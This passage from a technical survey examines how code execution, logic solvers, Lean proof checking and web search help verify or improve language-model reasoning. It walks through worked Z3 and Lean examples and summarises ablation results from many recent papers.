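This suggests giving the two jobs to different models. Hamdi and colleagues paired Fable and Astra, with one writing the program and the other testing it without seeing the source code. In the better arrangement, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any model working alone in either system. But the researchers did not test Fable or Astra alone in those systems, so the improvement may come from using stronger models.

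### A second independent program

Engineers have long tried to catch mistakes by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote 48 working versions of a program that uses geometric conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

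A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that version, the average would have been 173.

The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Versions by different agents in different programming languages shared this error, and voting among versions can't correct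 an error that most of them make.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A single program solved 88% of the problems and a majority vote of five solved 91%, which is less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

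For a single mathematical question, a second program can also take a different approach. This one solves the earlier divisor problem by testing the conditions directly:

```python
from math import gcd, lcm

print(min(m + n for m in range(1, 127) for n in range(1, 127)
          if gcd(m, n) == 6 and lcm(m, n) == 126))
```

It prints 60, but the first program printed 55, so at least one of the programs is wrong. It is also easier to compare with the question because both conditions appear in the last line. Both numbers must divide 126, so neither can be larger than 126. The search therefore covers every possible case and proves that 60 is the minimum.

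## Checking steps with logic solvers and proof assistants

The last program tried every case of the divisor problem, but most claims cover too many cases for that. A logic solver or a proof assistant can still show that a conclusion follows from stated premises in every case. These tools can check inferences that a person would have to judge when reading ordinary code or a web page.

### One claim in Python, Z3 and Lean

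Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, give a puzzle about test scores. Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model reasoning in prose concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob. Python can test this on one set of scores:

```python
alice, bob, charlie, diana = 90, 70, 60, 80
print(alice > bob and charlie < alice and diana > charlie)
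print(diana > bob)
```

It prints `True` twice, so these scores fit both the premises and the conclusion. Other scores might not.

Z3, a widely used logic solver, treats the scores as unknowns. To test whether a conclusion follows, we give Z3 the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, and ask whether they can all be true together:

```python
from z3 import Ints, Solver

alice, bob, charlie, diana = Ints("alice bob charlie diana")
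solver = Solver()
solver.add(alice > bob, charlie < alice, diana > charlie)
solver.add(diana <= bob)
print(solver.check())
```

It prints `sat`, short for "satisfiable", which means that some scores fit all the premises without Diana beating Bob. The model's conclusion therefore doesn't follow. Z3 can also supply a counterexample, such as 3 for Alice, 2 for Bob, 0 for Charlie and 1 for Diana.

If the puzzle also included the premise that Charlie scored higher than Bob, we would add `charlie > bob` before the check, and Z3 would print `unsat`. This means that no whole-number scores fit the premises and break the conclusion, so the conclusion holds in all of the infinitely many cases that fit the premises. On harder problems, Z3 may return `unknown` or run out of time.

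In Lean, a proof assistant, we state the corrected claim and supply a proof:

```lean
example (alice bob charlie diana : Int)
    (h1 : charlie > bob) (h2 : diana > charlie) :
    diana > bob := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the claim, and `omega` is a built-in procedure that looks for a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of the proof. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust `omega`, or a language model that wrote a longer proof. With Z3, the reader normally has to trust the solver itself. Lean can also express most of modern mathematics, but someone has to find the proof, and a failure to find one doesn't show that the claim is false.

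Neither tool can check whether the premise that Charlie beat Bob was in the puzzle. If a model wrongly adds that premise, the faulty conclusion it draws from it passes both checks.

### Translating a finished trace into logic

Models mostly reason in prose, so a language model has to translate each step into a formal language before a solver can check it. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects, such as "every child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies". The input is a question, a model's chain of thought and sometimes a source document.

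Z3 checks whether each translated step contradicts or follows from what the earlier steps established. If the step does neither, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the document or common sense. If the model finds none, the step counts as "ungrounded". A step that the model can't express in the logic counts as "untranslatable". The output lists the errors and every premise that the reasoning needs, in ordinary language and with its source.

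In VeriCoT's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model writes that he is at most 18 in 2023. This follows from his birth year only with a premise that VeriCoT adds, that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A reader can see the premise and decide whether to accept it.

Feng and colleagues write that the method would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with that premise. By their definitions, the statement should be ungrounded, because an age of 14 would satisfy both. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age.

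They tested the method on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model:

| Subject of the questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sets of invented rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A trace that passes is more likely to have the right answer, but only slightly more likely in biomedicine. In biomedicine and tax law, most traces with right answers fail. On the tax questions, for example, the model answered 80.0% correctly, but only 13.2% of its traces both passed and had the right answer. When the researchers switched off the search for premises, at most 3.3% of traces passed on any subject, so almost all of this reasoning depends on unstated assumptions.

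The model could also use the error report to revise its reasoning. These revisions raised the verification pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but accuracy changed by less than two points on each subject.

### A small language for reasoning steps

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, require less of the translation. They turn a trace into a small language with four kinds of step, which the ticket problem can illustrate in simplified form:

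```
ASSUME    the shopper has 40 euros
ASSUME    two tickets cost 10 euros each
COMPUTE   left = 40 - 10 * 2
CONCLUDE  the shopper has 20 euros left
```

The fourth kind, `DEDUCE`, is for inferences that involve no calculation. Each step also lists the earlier steps it depends on. Zhong and colleagues call such a trace "compilable" because software can read its structure and run its calculations.

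Software checks that no step relies on a later one, that the calculations are right, and that the trace meets any condition written as code. A language model judges the rest, including the deductions and whether the conclusion follows. A trace can therefore compile and still contain a bad inference that the language model missed. VeriCoT instead uses the solver Z3 to check inferences.

To guard against translation errors, VeryTrace also has one model read only the question and write down its facts and conditions before another model translates the trace. A translator working from the trace alone might leave out a condition that the reasoning violated, such as the earlier problem's requirement that the greatest common divisor be 6.

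If a check fails, the original model receives a report on the faulty step and tries again, up to five times. With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking in every role, this raised the score on AIME 2025 from 25 to 27 of 30 problems. Success at planning a robot's route rose from 60.3% to 89.3%, and accuracy on puzzles about family relationships rose from 36.0% to 70.0%. A simpler method, in which the model wrote questions to check its own answer, did about as well on the family puzzles, at 70.3%. That method reached only 70.0% in route planning, where software can check the robot's position after every move.

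### Checking during the reasoning

VeriCoT and VeryTrace work on finished traces, whereas Cao and colleagues trained models to write formal checks as they reason. They started with correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each one into steps, with a short program and an expected output for each step. They then ran the programs. If a program's output differed slightly from the expected one, a model rewrote the prose to match the program's output. If the two clearly conflicted, they discarded the example.

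After training on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning. The reward formula covers only the final answer, the format and the use of tools, so it does not penalize a false step if the answer is right. The paper nevertheless describes its method as penalizing faulty intermediate steps.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained on the same problems in prose. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because the developer's instruction-trained version of the model scored 43.7%. The programs also do ordinary arithmetic, so not all of the gain comes from logic. SimpleTIR, a model of the same size that uses Python mainly to calculate, scored 41.0% on AIME 2024, against 20.8% for the model with formal checks. On KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles with unfamiliar rules, the model with formal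 checks scored 51.0% and SimpleTIR 37.0%.

An early version of the training required a formal check after every step, which made the model worse at mathematics. One problem asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of three consecutive whole numbers. The expected answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10), and trying a few small cubes is enough to find it. The model instead wrote a confused Z3 script, received the output "DISPROVED", and answered 81, which isn't a cube. Cao and colleagues then let the model calculate directly and use formal checks only where they helped.

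They also report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with correct answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. Some of these steps may have been sound, since a bad translation can make a true statement look false.

### Writing proofs in Lean

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models write Lean proofs of advanced mathematics. The benchmark has 341 tasks from 24 sources, mostly university course materials. Experts with at least a PhD stated each theorem in Lean, and the model had to prove it, adding any missing definitions and intermediate results. The scores therefore measure whether a model can formalise a proof, not whether it can state the theorem correctly.

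With up to $200 of computing per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks (82%), Claude Opus 5 solved 211 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201. There were 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved. In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs used was in supporting definitions and results rather than in the main proofs.

Arnal and colleagues then removed tools on a sample of 72 tasks. The models normally had Loogle, a search engine for Lean's main library, Mathlib. They could also run Lean, either on short pieces of code in a scratchpad or as a full build of the solution.

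| Tools | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| No Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No full build | 24 | 39 |
| No scratchpad or build | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

The models solved almost nothing when they had Loogle, a search tool for a mathematical library, but couldn't run the proof assistant Lean. Losing Loogle made almost no difference. This is a rare direct comparison of execution with search, but the task favours execution because a proof counts only if Lean accepts it, and Lean's error messages show exactly what is wrong. It is also a limited test of search, since Loogle doesn't cover the web, the models could still look through files without it, and the task already supplied the theorem.

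In 2026, AI systems also produced Lean-checked proofs of major open problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents such a proof for a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports further results.

### Whether the formal statement means the same thing

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the original question, just as a Python program can solve the wrong problem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search and run Lean, produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well formed. Two language models judged 67 of these unfaithful to the textbook, and most human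 reviewers agreed in 54 cases, more than a quarter of the translations that compiled.

One of them concerns a set of matrices that is closed under multiplication and inverses. The textbook statement is that any such nonempty set contains the identity matrix. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

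Lean's arithmetic has similar traps. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists several, including that 2/0 equals 0 and that subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. If a shopper with 40 euros buys five 10-euro tickets, Lean calculates the balance as 0 using natural numbers and −10 using integers.

Feedback from Lean can make such errors harder to see. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted by only 27. Search raised the two shares by about 10 and 9 points. The model responds to error messages by changing the statement until Lean accepts it, and the change may alter the meaning.

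Misrepresenting a step is a particular problem when the purpose is to find mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. Often the system had silently corrected a student's small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because the Lean version would not otherwise compile.

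Newer models translate much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced statements that GPT-5.2 accepted in 83% of cases, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own statements. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements that compiled, but a second review by stronger models classified only 4 of them as real errors. That review had missed about one error in six in an earlier test, and Opus was one of the reviewers of its own work. Nobody checked the accepted statements, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data.

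### Ways to check a formal statement

Expert review is the most direct method, but experts don't always agree. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. The two language models together matched the human majority on 54 of 59 cases. *FaithSieve* (2026) asks a model for more specific judgements, such as whether the objects are the same and whether an implication points in the right direction. The statement passes only if it scores well enough overall and on every critical part.

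Software can also look for signs of a bad statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that search for counterexamples, contradictory premises, and possible divisions by zero. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so a model can prove the theorem without solving the problem. In 13 versions of five benchmarks, the checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of a defect. Some findings are duplicates because the versions share problems.

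Another approach is to compare several translations of the same sentence. Zhang and colleagues took 40 statements that an expert had approved and used software to try to prove each one equivalent to other accepted versions. It succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs and left the rest undecided. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses disagreement between translations as a warning that the original wording is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every translation may contain the same misreading.

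*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence through linguistic analysis. It certifies a formula only if the formula is logically equivalent to one of these readings, and it can abstain when the check is inconclusive. The certificate still depends on the derived readings being legitimate.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a correct final verdict doesn't prove the translation is correct. In the original score puzzle, a translator could leave out the premise that Alice beat Bob, and Z3 would still correctly report that Diana need not have beaten Bob.

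### True premises and the cost of a proof

Even a faithful translation can start from a false premise. VeriCoT helps by listing the premises, which a second language model then evaluates. That model rated 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from a document as supported by it, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. These figures depend on the second model's accuracy. A premise drawn from a document needs the same scrutiny as a citation.

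*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's explanation of code as correct if the code has the properties the model describes and those properties imply the model's conclusion. The paper's method checks only the second condition. It confirmed the model's reasoning about 13 of 20 software errors and caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent. In one example, the model assumed that two functions, `has_value` and `IsEmpty`, always give opposite results. A solver would accept the conclusion that follows from this assumption, but checking the assumption itself requires the code of the two functions.

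Formal checks also take more work than rerunning a program. When Cao and colleagues added them to reinforcement learning, training time roughly doubled. Arnal and colleagues needed one expert to write each theorem and another to review it, and generating the proof with a model then cost up to $200. Checking a finished proof takes much less work, because Lean can recheck it automatically and a reader who accepts the theorem's wording and definitions doesn't need to follow the proof.

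## Which tasks gain from code, from search and from both

The experiment with Lean and Loogle tested which tools a model needed for writing proofs by removing them one at a time. The same method, called ablation, can be used to compare Python with a web search engine on other tasks. It is a better test than comparing two models, because models usually differ in much more than their tools.

### Removing one tool

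Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to use both tools within one response. The questions covered facts, mathematics and a mixed group meant to require both a search and a calculation. The researchers then removed parts of the version with 3 billion parameters:

| Version | Facts | Mathematics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 46.9% | 60.5% | 46.4% |
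| No search | 14.4% | 62.7% | 13.8% |
| No code | 46.1% | 42.8% | 36.0% |
| No written reasoning | 45.7% | 52.3% | 39.9% |

Each tool made a large difference on the kind of question it suits and almost none on the other. The slight rise in mathematics without search may be chance. Removing the prose reasoning also lowered the mathematics score by 8 points, even though the model could still run code. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the researchers retrained the model for each row. If they only switched a tool off, the losses may be larger than for a model trained without it.

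The results for mixed questions are less reliable. One question, on the number of days between the launches of Artemis I and the first Starship, needs two dates and a subtraction, like the earlier Apollo example. But many others need only a lookup, such as the closing value of the Dow Jones index on a given day. The 10-point loss without code therefore probably understates how much code helps when a question requires a calculation.

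Some of the reference answers are also wrong. One gives the number of solar panels installed in Spain from 2020 to 2024 as 1,942, when the true figure is in the millions. Wu and colleagues kept only questions on which three commercial models, using the same tools, had matched the reference answer, but a question with a wrong reference answer can pass this check if the models make the same error.

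*MARS* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,154 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model could use Python, Google Search and Google Scholar. It scored 7.4% with all three, 6.2% without Python, 6.0% without Google Search and 6.7% without Scholar. It scored 6.1% with Google Search alone and 4.6% with Python alone.

Removing a tool sometimes raised a subject's score. The chemistry score rose from 3% to 7% without Scholar, and the computer science score from 5.8% to 7.1% without Google Search. Chen, Qiao and colleagues suggest that a poorly used tool can bring in irrelevant material that distracts the model. This is plausible, but the gains are only about four questions in chemistry and three in computer science.

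When Python was removed, the largest drop was in the humanities, from 11.9% to 8.3%, although the paper says mathematics and physics were hurt most. Missing calculations are an unlikely cause of the drop in the humanities. The model used Python only about once in every 20 questions, so chance probably explains much of the difference between subjects.

### Models trained on one tool

*Tool-Star* compares a model trained with both code and search against models of the same size trained with only one of them. Mathematics scores are the percentage of correct answers, and scores on factual questions measure how much the wording of the answer overlaps with the reference answer.

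| Model | Trained to use | MATH500 | GSM8K | HotpotQA (facts) | Bamboogle (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Neither | 63.0 | 75.0 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| ToRL | Code | 72.0 | 84.4 | 37.9 | 25.4 |
| Search-R1 | Search | 26.0 | 43.0 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| Tool-Star | Both | 72.0 | 85.0 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

The code-trained model did worse on factual questions, even though it received five retrieved documents with each one. The search-trained model did far worse in mathematics than the model it started from. Tool-Star matched or beat both models in their own domains, but it was also trained on example solutions in a separate stage, so the second tool may not explain all of its lead.

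It is less certain that training on search makes a model worse at mathematics. *AutoTIR* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for 7-billion-parameter models. The untrained model solved 18.6% of GSM8K, and Search-R1 solved 56.2%. For models with the same names, Wu and colleagues report 62.5% for the untrained model and 26.9% for Search-R1. *AutoTIR* counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so many of the untrained model's answers may have been marked wrong only because of their formatting. Both studies found that models trained on one tool do poorly on the other tool's tasks, but they differ on whether the training made them worse.

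### Code outside mathematics

Code can also help with tasks that don't resemble calculation. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared each of four ordinary models with a related model that its developer had trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1. The ordinary models could alternate between prose and Python for up to ten turns. Each also received two worked examples that it had written while attempting five practice problems. The researchers chose the examples that most helped the model with the other practice problems.

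The table gives averages over the four pairs. The creativity score measures how different the chosen words are in meaning, and the other scores are percentages.

| Task | Ordinary model in prose | Ordinary model with code and examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
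| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Listing unrelated words (Creativity) | 76.1 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting misspellings (Typos) | 52.3 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 51.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | 39.7 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 48.8 | 71.8 |

Only the last two tasks are mathematical, and on one of them, AIME, the reasoning models kept a large lead. Averaged over all the tasks, three of the four ordinary models (all but Qwen 3) beat their reasoning counterparts.

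In a writing task, code can check a draft. One Collie problem requires a paragraph of four sentences that end with particular words. The model wrote a draft in prose, used Python to compare the last word of each sentence with the list, and corrected a mistake it found. Python can test such constraints exactly, though it can't judge the quality of the paragraph. It can also count letters exactly. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model spelled out "strawberry" with a letter missing and counted two r's, while one line of Python counted three.

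The reasoning models had neither the interpreter nor the examples, so the comparison does not show that running code is better than long reasoning. The examples were also essential. Giving the ordinary models Python without examples raised their average only from 46.6 to 48.3, and lowered their scores on reading comprehension and misspellings. DeepSeek V3's average rose from 44.7 to 50.1 with prose examples alone, and to 70.1 with examples and the interpreter.

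Not every gain comes from Python. Zhang and colleagues examined how one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved the problems. About 80% of its reasoning on logic puzzles was in code, compared with about 20% on AIME and 10% on the creativity task. It rarely used code on reading comprehension, so the improvement there must have come mostly from the examples.

Access to a code interpreter can lower a model's scores if the model hasn't been trained to use it. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an interpreter to Qwen2.5-7B without this training. The model's score fell from 51.9% to 18.0% on MATH-500 and from 32.4% to 28.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After reinforcement learning with code on mathematical problems alone, it scored 86.0% on MATH-500 and 35.6% on GPQA. It also improved on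 a set of questions from many subjects, including physics, business and philosophy. The study didn't train a comparison model on the same problems in prose, so its results can't show how much of this improvement depended on code.

### Learning which tool to use

A model with two tools has to decide whether to use either. AutoTIR trains this choice directly with the reward

*r* = 0.1 × action reward + 0.9 × answer reward.

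The action reward is 1 for a suitable tool and −1 for an unsuitable one. The answer reward is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. When the two are combined, a correct answer earns 1.0 with a suitable tool and 0.8 with an unsuitable one, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.19 or −0.01. The total reward thus depends much more on the answer than on the choice of tool. For general instructions, where the best choice is unclear, the action reward is always 1, so the model can try different tools without penalty.

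This taught the model to separate the two domains, but the rule is crude because it treats code as the wrong tool for any question labelled factual and search as the wrong tool for any question labelled mathematical. A model that looked up the two Apollo dates and subtracted them in Python could lose reward for the subtraction. Tool-Star instead adds 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer that used both tools. This suits the Apollo question, but it also rewards an unnecessary search before a calculation because, like the first rule, it doesn't measure whether a particular call helped.

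Penalizing unsuitable tool calls seemed to help AutoTIR. Without the penalty, its score on MATH500 fell from 62.6% to 58.2%. Wei and colleagues also tried requiring tools for instructions where code seemed obviously useful, such as those about length or letter frequency. This lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 51.0% to 44.4%. The untrained model had scored 67.7%, so AutoTIR followed instructions less well after training, even though it was trained to choose its tools. The models trained only on code or only on search scored between 13% and 29%.

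Extra tool calls take time and money, and they can also lower accuracy. In *WebSeer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on example solutions with long chains of calls to a search engine, a page reader and Python.

| Model | Calls per HotpotQA question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.0 → 9.2 | 52.0% → 46.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 3.6 → 13.4 | 62.9% → 68.8% |

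Making more tool calls helped the larger model but not the smaller one. Reinforcement learning then reduced the larger model's calls to between five and eight on most questions. He and colleagues did not test the larger model without Python, so the study is evidence about how much to use tools, not which tool to use.

Some overuse of search has no visible effect on the answers. Wu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 searched much more often than their own model on simple factual questions but was no more accurate (51.0%, against 52.1% for their model). It sometimes searched when it already had the information it needed.

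### Programs that search

Code and search need not be separate steps. A program can send the queries itself and pass only part of the results to the model. Here is a simple example for the Apollo 17 question, in which `search` stands for whatever function the search tool provides:

```python
for page in search("Apollo 17 Moon landing date"):
    for line in page.text.splitlines():
        if "December 1972" in line and "land" in line:
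            print(page.url, line)
```

The model reads the printed lines instead of several full web pages. Anthropic's *Aumentare la precisione e l'efficacia delle ricerche sul web* (2026) calls this dynamic filtering and compares two models with and without it. Both models could search the web in either case and had no other tools.

| Model | BrowseComp | DeepsearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% → 46.6% | 52.6% → 59.4% |
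| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% → 61.6% | 69.8% → 77.3% |

BrowseComp questions require a model to find one obscure fact. DeepsearchQA questions require a complete list of items, and the score combines the share of returned items that are right with the share of right items that the model found. Neither benchmark mainly tests calculation, so the gains on them indicate that code can help a model find facts as well as compute with them. The company that sells the feature ran the test, and it covered only two models, but the gains are large and consistent.

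Filtering reduced the input by 24% on average, but writing the filters also takes tokens. Weighted by price, token use fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus, so some of the improvement for Opus may come from doing more work. Tavily's *dynamic filtering let the model program its own search filters* reports that models calling search from code cost $4.65 per query, compared with $0.37 for another approach, and made repeated syntax errors. Tavily sells search software, so it has an interest in the result.

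When a model searches for pages and then filters them with code, only part of the run can be repeated. If someone has saved the pages, a checker can rerun the filter and get exactly the same lines. The code doesn't make it easier to check the search itself or the step from the printed lines to the answer.

Such a check could reveal two faults in the example's filter, neither of which causes an error when the program runs. The filter looks for "December 1972", so it drops every page that writes "December 11, 1972", the usual American form. It would also keep the sentence "The mission launched on 7 December 1972 and landed four days later", from which a model could mistakenly take the launch date.

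When part of a search is written in code, the filter's rule for discarding text is explicit, so a checker can find what the filter missed or try a different rule. There is no exact record of what a model overlooks when it reads a full page. This advantage of code fits the claim of Bai and colleagues. The checker needs the original pages, though, because the discarded text never enters the model's context and so isn't in a record of it. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool run from inside code in this way by default, but developers can choose direct searches instead.

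*MARS* shortens search results without code. Its model gathered about 22 web pages per question on Humanity's Last Exam, and a second copy of the model with different instructions summarised them for a stated purpose. Python's output went straight to the main model because it was already short. Without the summaries, the score fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. A summary can handle a date such as "December 11, 1972" where a simple filter fails. However, it can also misstate a page, and a checker has to read both the page and the summary to notice the error.

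### Frontier models with and without tools

Most of these ablations use small models from 2025. Developers publish scores for frontier models with and without tools, but they usually turn all the tools on or off together. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests, gives 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with them. The tools included web search, a page reader and code execution, and the model could also compress its earlier context to continue for up to 3 million tokens. Any of these could have produced the 7.9-point gain.

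Such tests also have to stop a model from finding the answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and had another model review the transcripts. Anthropic counted an answer as wrong if the reviewer confirmed that it came from a leaked source.

Python alone can greatly improve a frontier model's performance on tasks that involve files. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes a test with 100 requests based on real PDF documents. Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8%. Its score rose to 72.7% with Anthropic's internal harness (the software that runs the model and gives it instructions) and to 87.6% with Python tools. Python also helped every model on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design.

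The cleanest results for recent models come from two earlier tests that each turned a single tool on and off. Code greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on long logic puzzles, and web search greatly improved GPT-5.4's performance on fast-changing facts. Neither test compared all four conditions (no tools, code only, search only, and both) on the same questions, as a full comparison would.

### Matching the tool to the task

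One request can contain several kinds of task. If a user asks whether rents in their city have risen faster than wages, and whether the council has done enough about it, the model needs search to find the figures, code to compare them and judgement to assess the council's response. The table therefore classifies parts of a problem rather than whole questions.

| Task | Expected tool | Main evidence | Strength |
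|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Code | Running the model's program raised accuracy from 47.3% to 86.2% (Tong and colleagues) | Strong, though newer models may gain less |
| Combinatorial search | Code | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 of 100 long puzzles without code and 44 of 46 with it (Koplow and colleagues) | Strong, but the puzzle was artificial |
| Symbolic algebra | Code | Python's algebra library solved equations that models set up (Chen, Ma and colleagues) | Moderate, since few tests isolate algebra |
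| Recent facts | Search | All 13 models improved, by 2 to 31 points (Hu, Singh and colleagues) | Strong for accuracy, weaker for citations |
| Facts from several sources | Search, with code to filter results | Search added 74 points on two-step questions (Zhai and colleagues); filtering added 7 to 16 (Anthropic) | Strong for search, moderate for filtering |
| Calculation over retrieved data | Both | Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 13.8% without search and 36.0% without code (Wu and colleagues) | Moderate, from one small model and flawed questions |
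| Open judgement | Neither, except to check facts or stated constraints | Reading comprehension improved with almost no code (Zhang and colleagues) | Weak |

In algebra and geometry, how much code helps depends on whether the model can turn the problem into equations. This fits Lin and Xu's finding that code helps most with algorithmic problems.

The evidence on questions of open judgement is weak, partly because they rarely have an answer key. The reading comprehension test has one, so it is only a rough substitute for questions like whether the council has done enough about housing. A model could use search to find what the council did and code to count the homes it built, but someone would still have to decide how many homes were enough.
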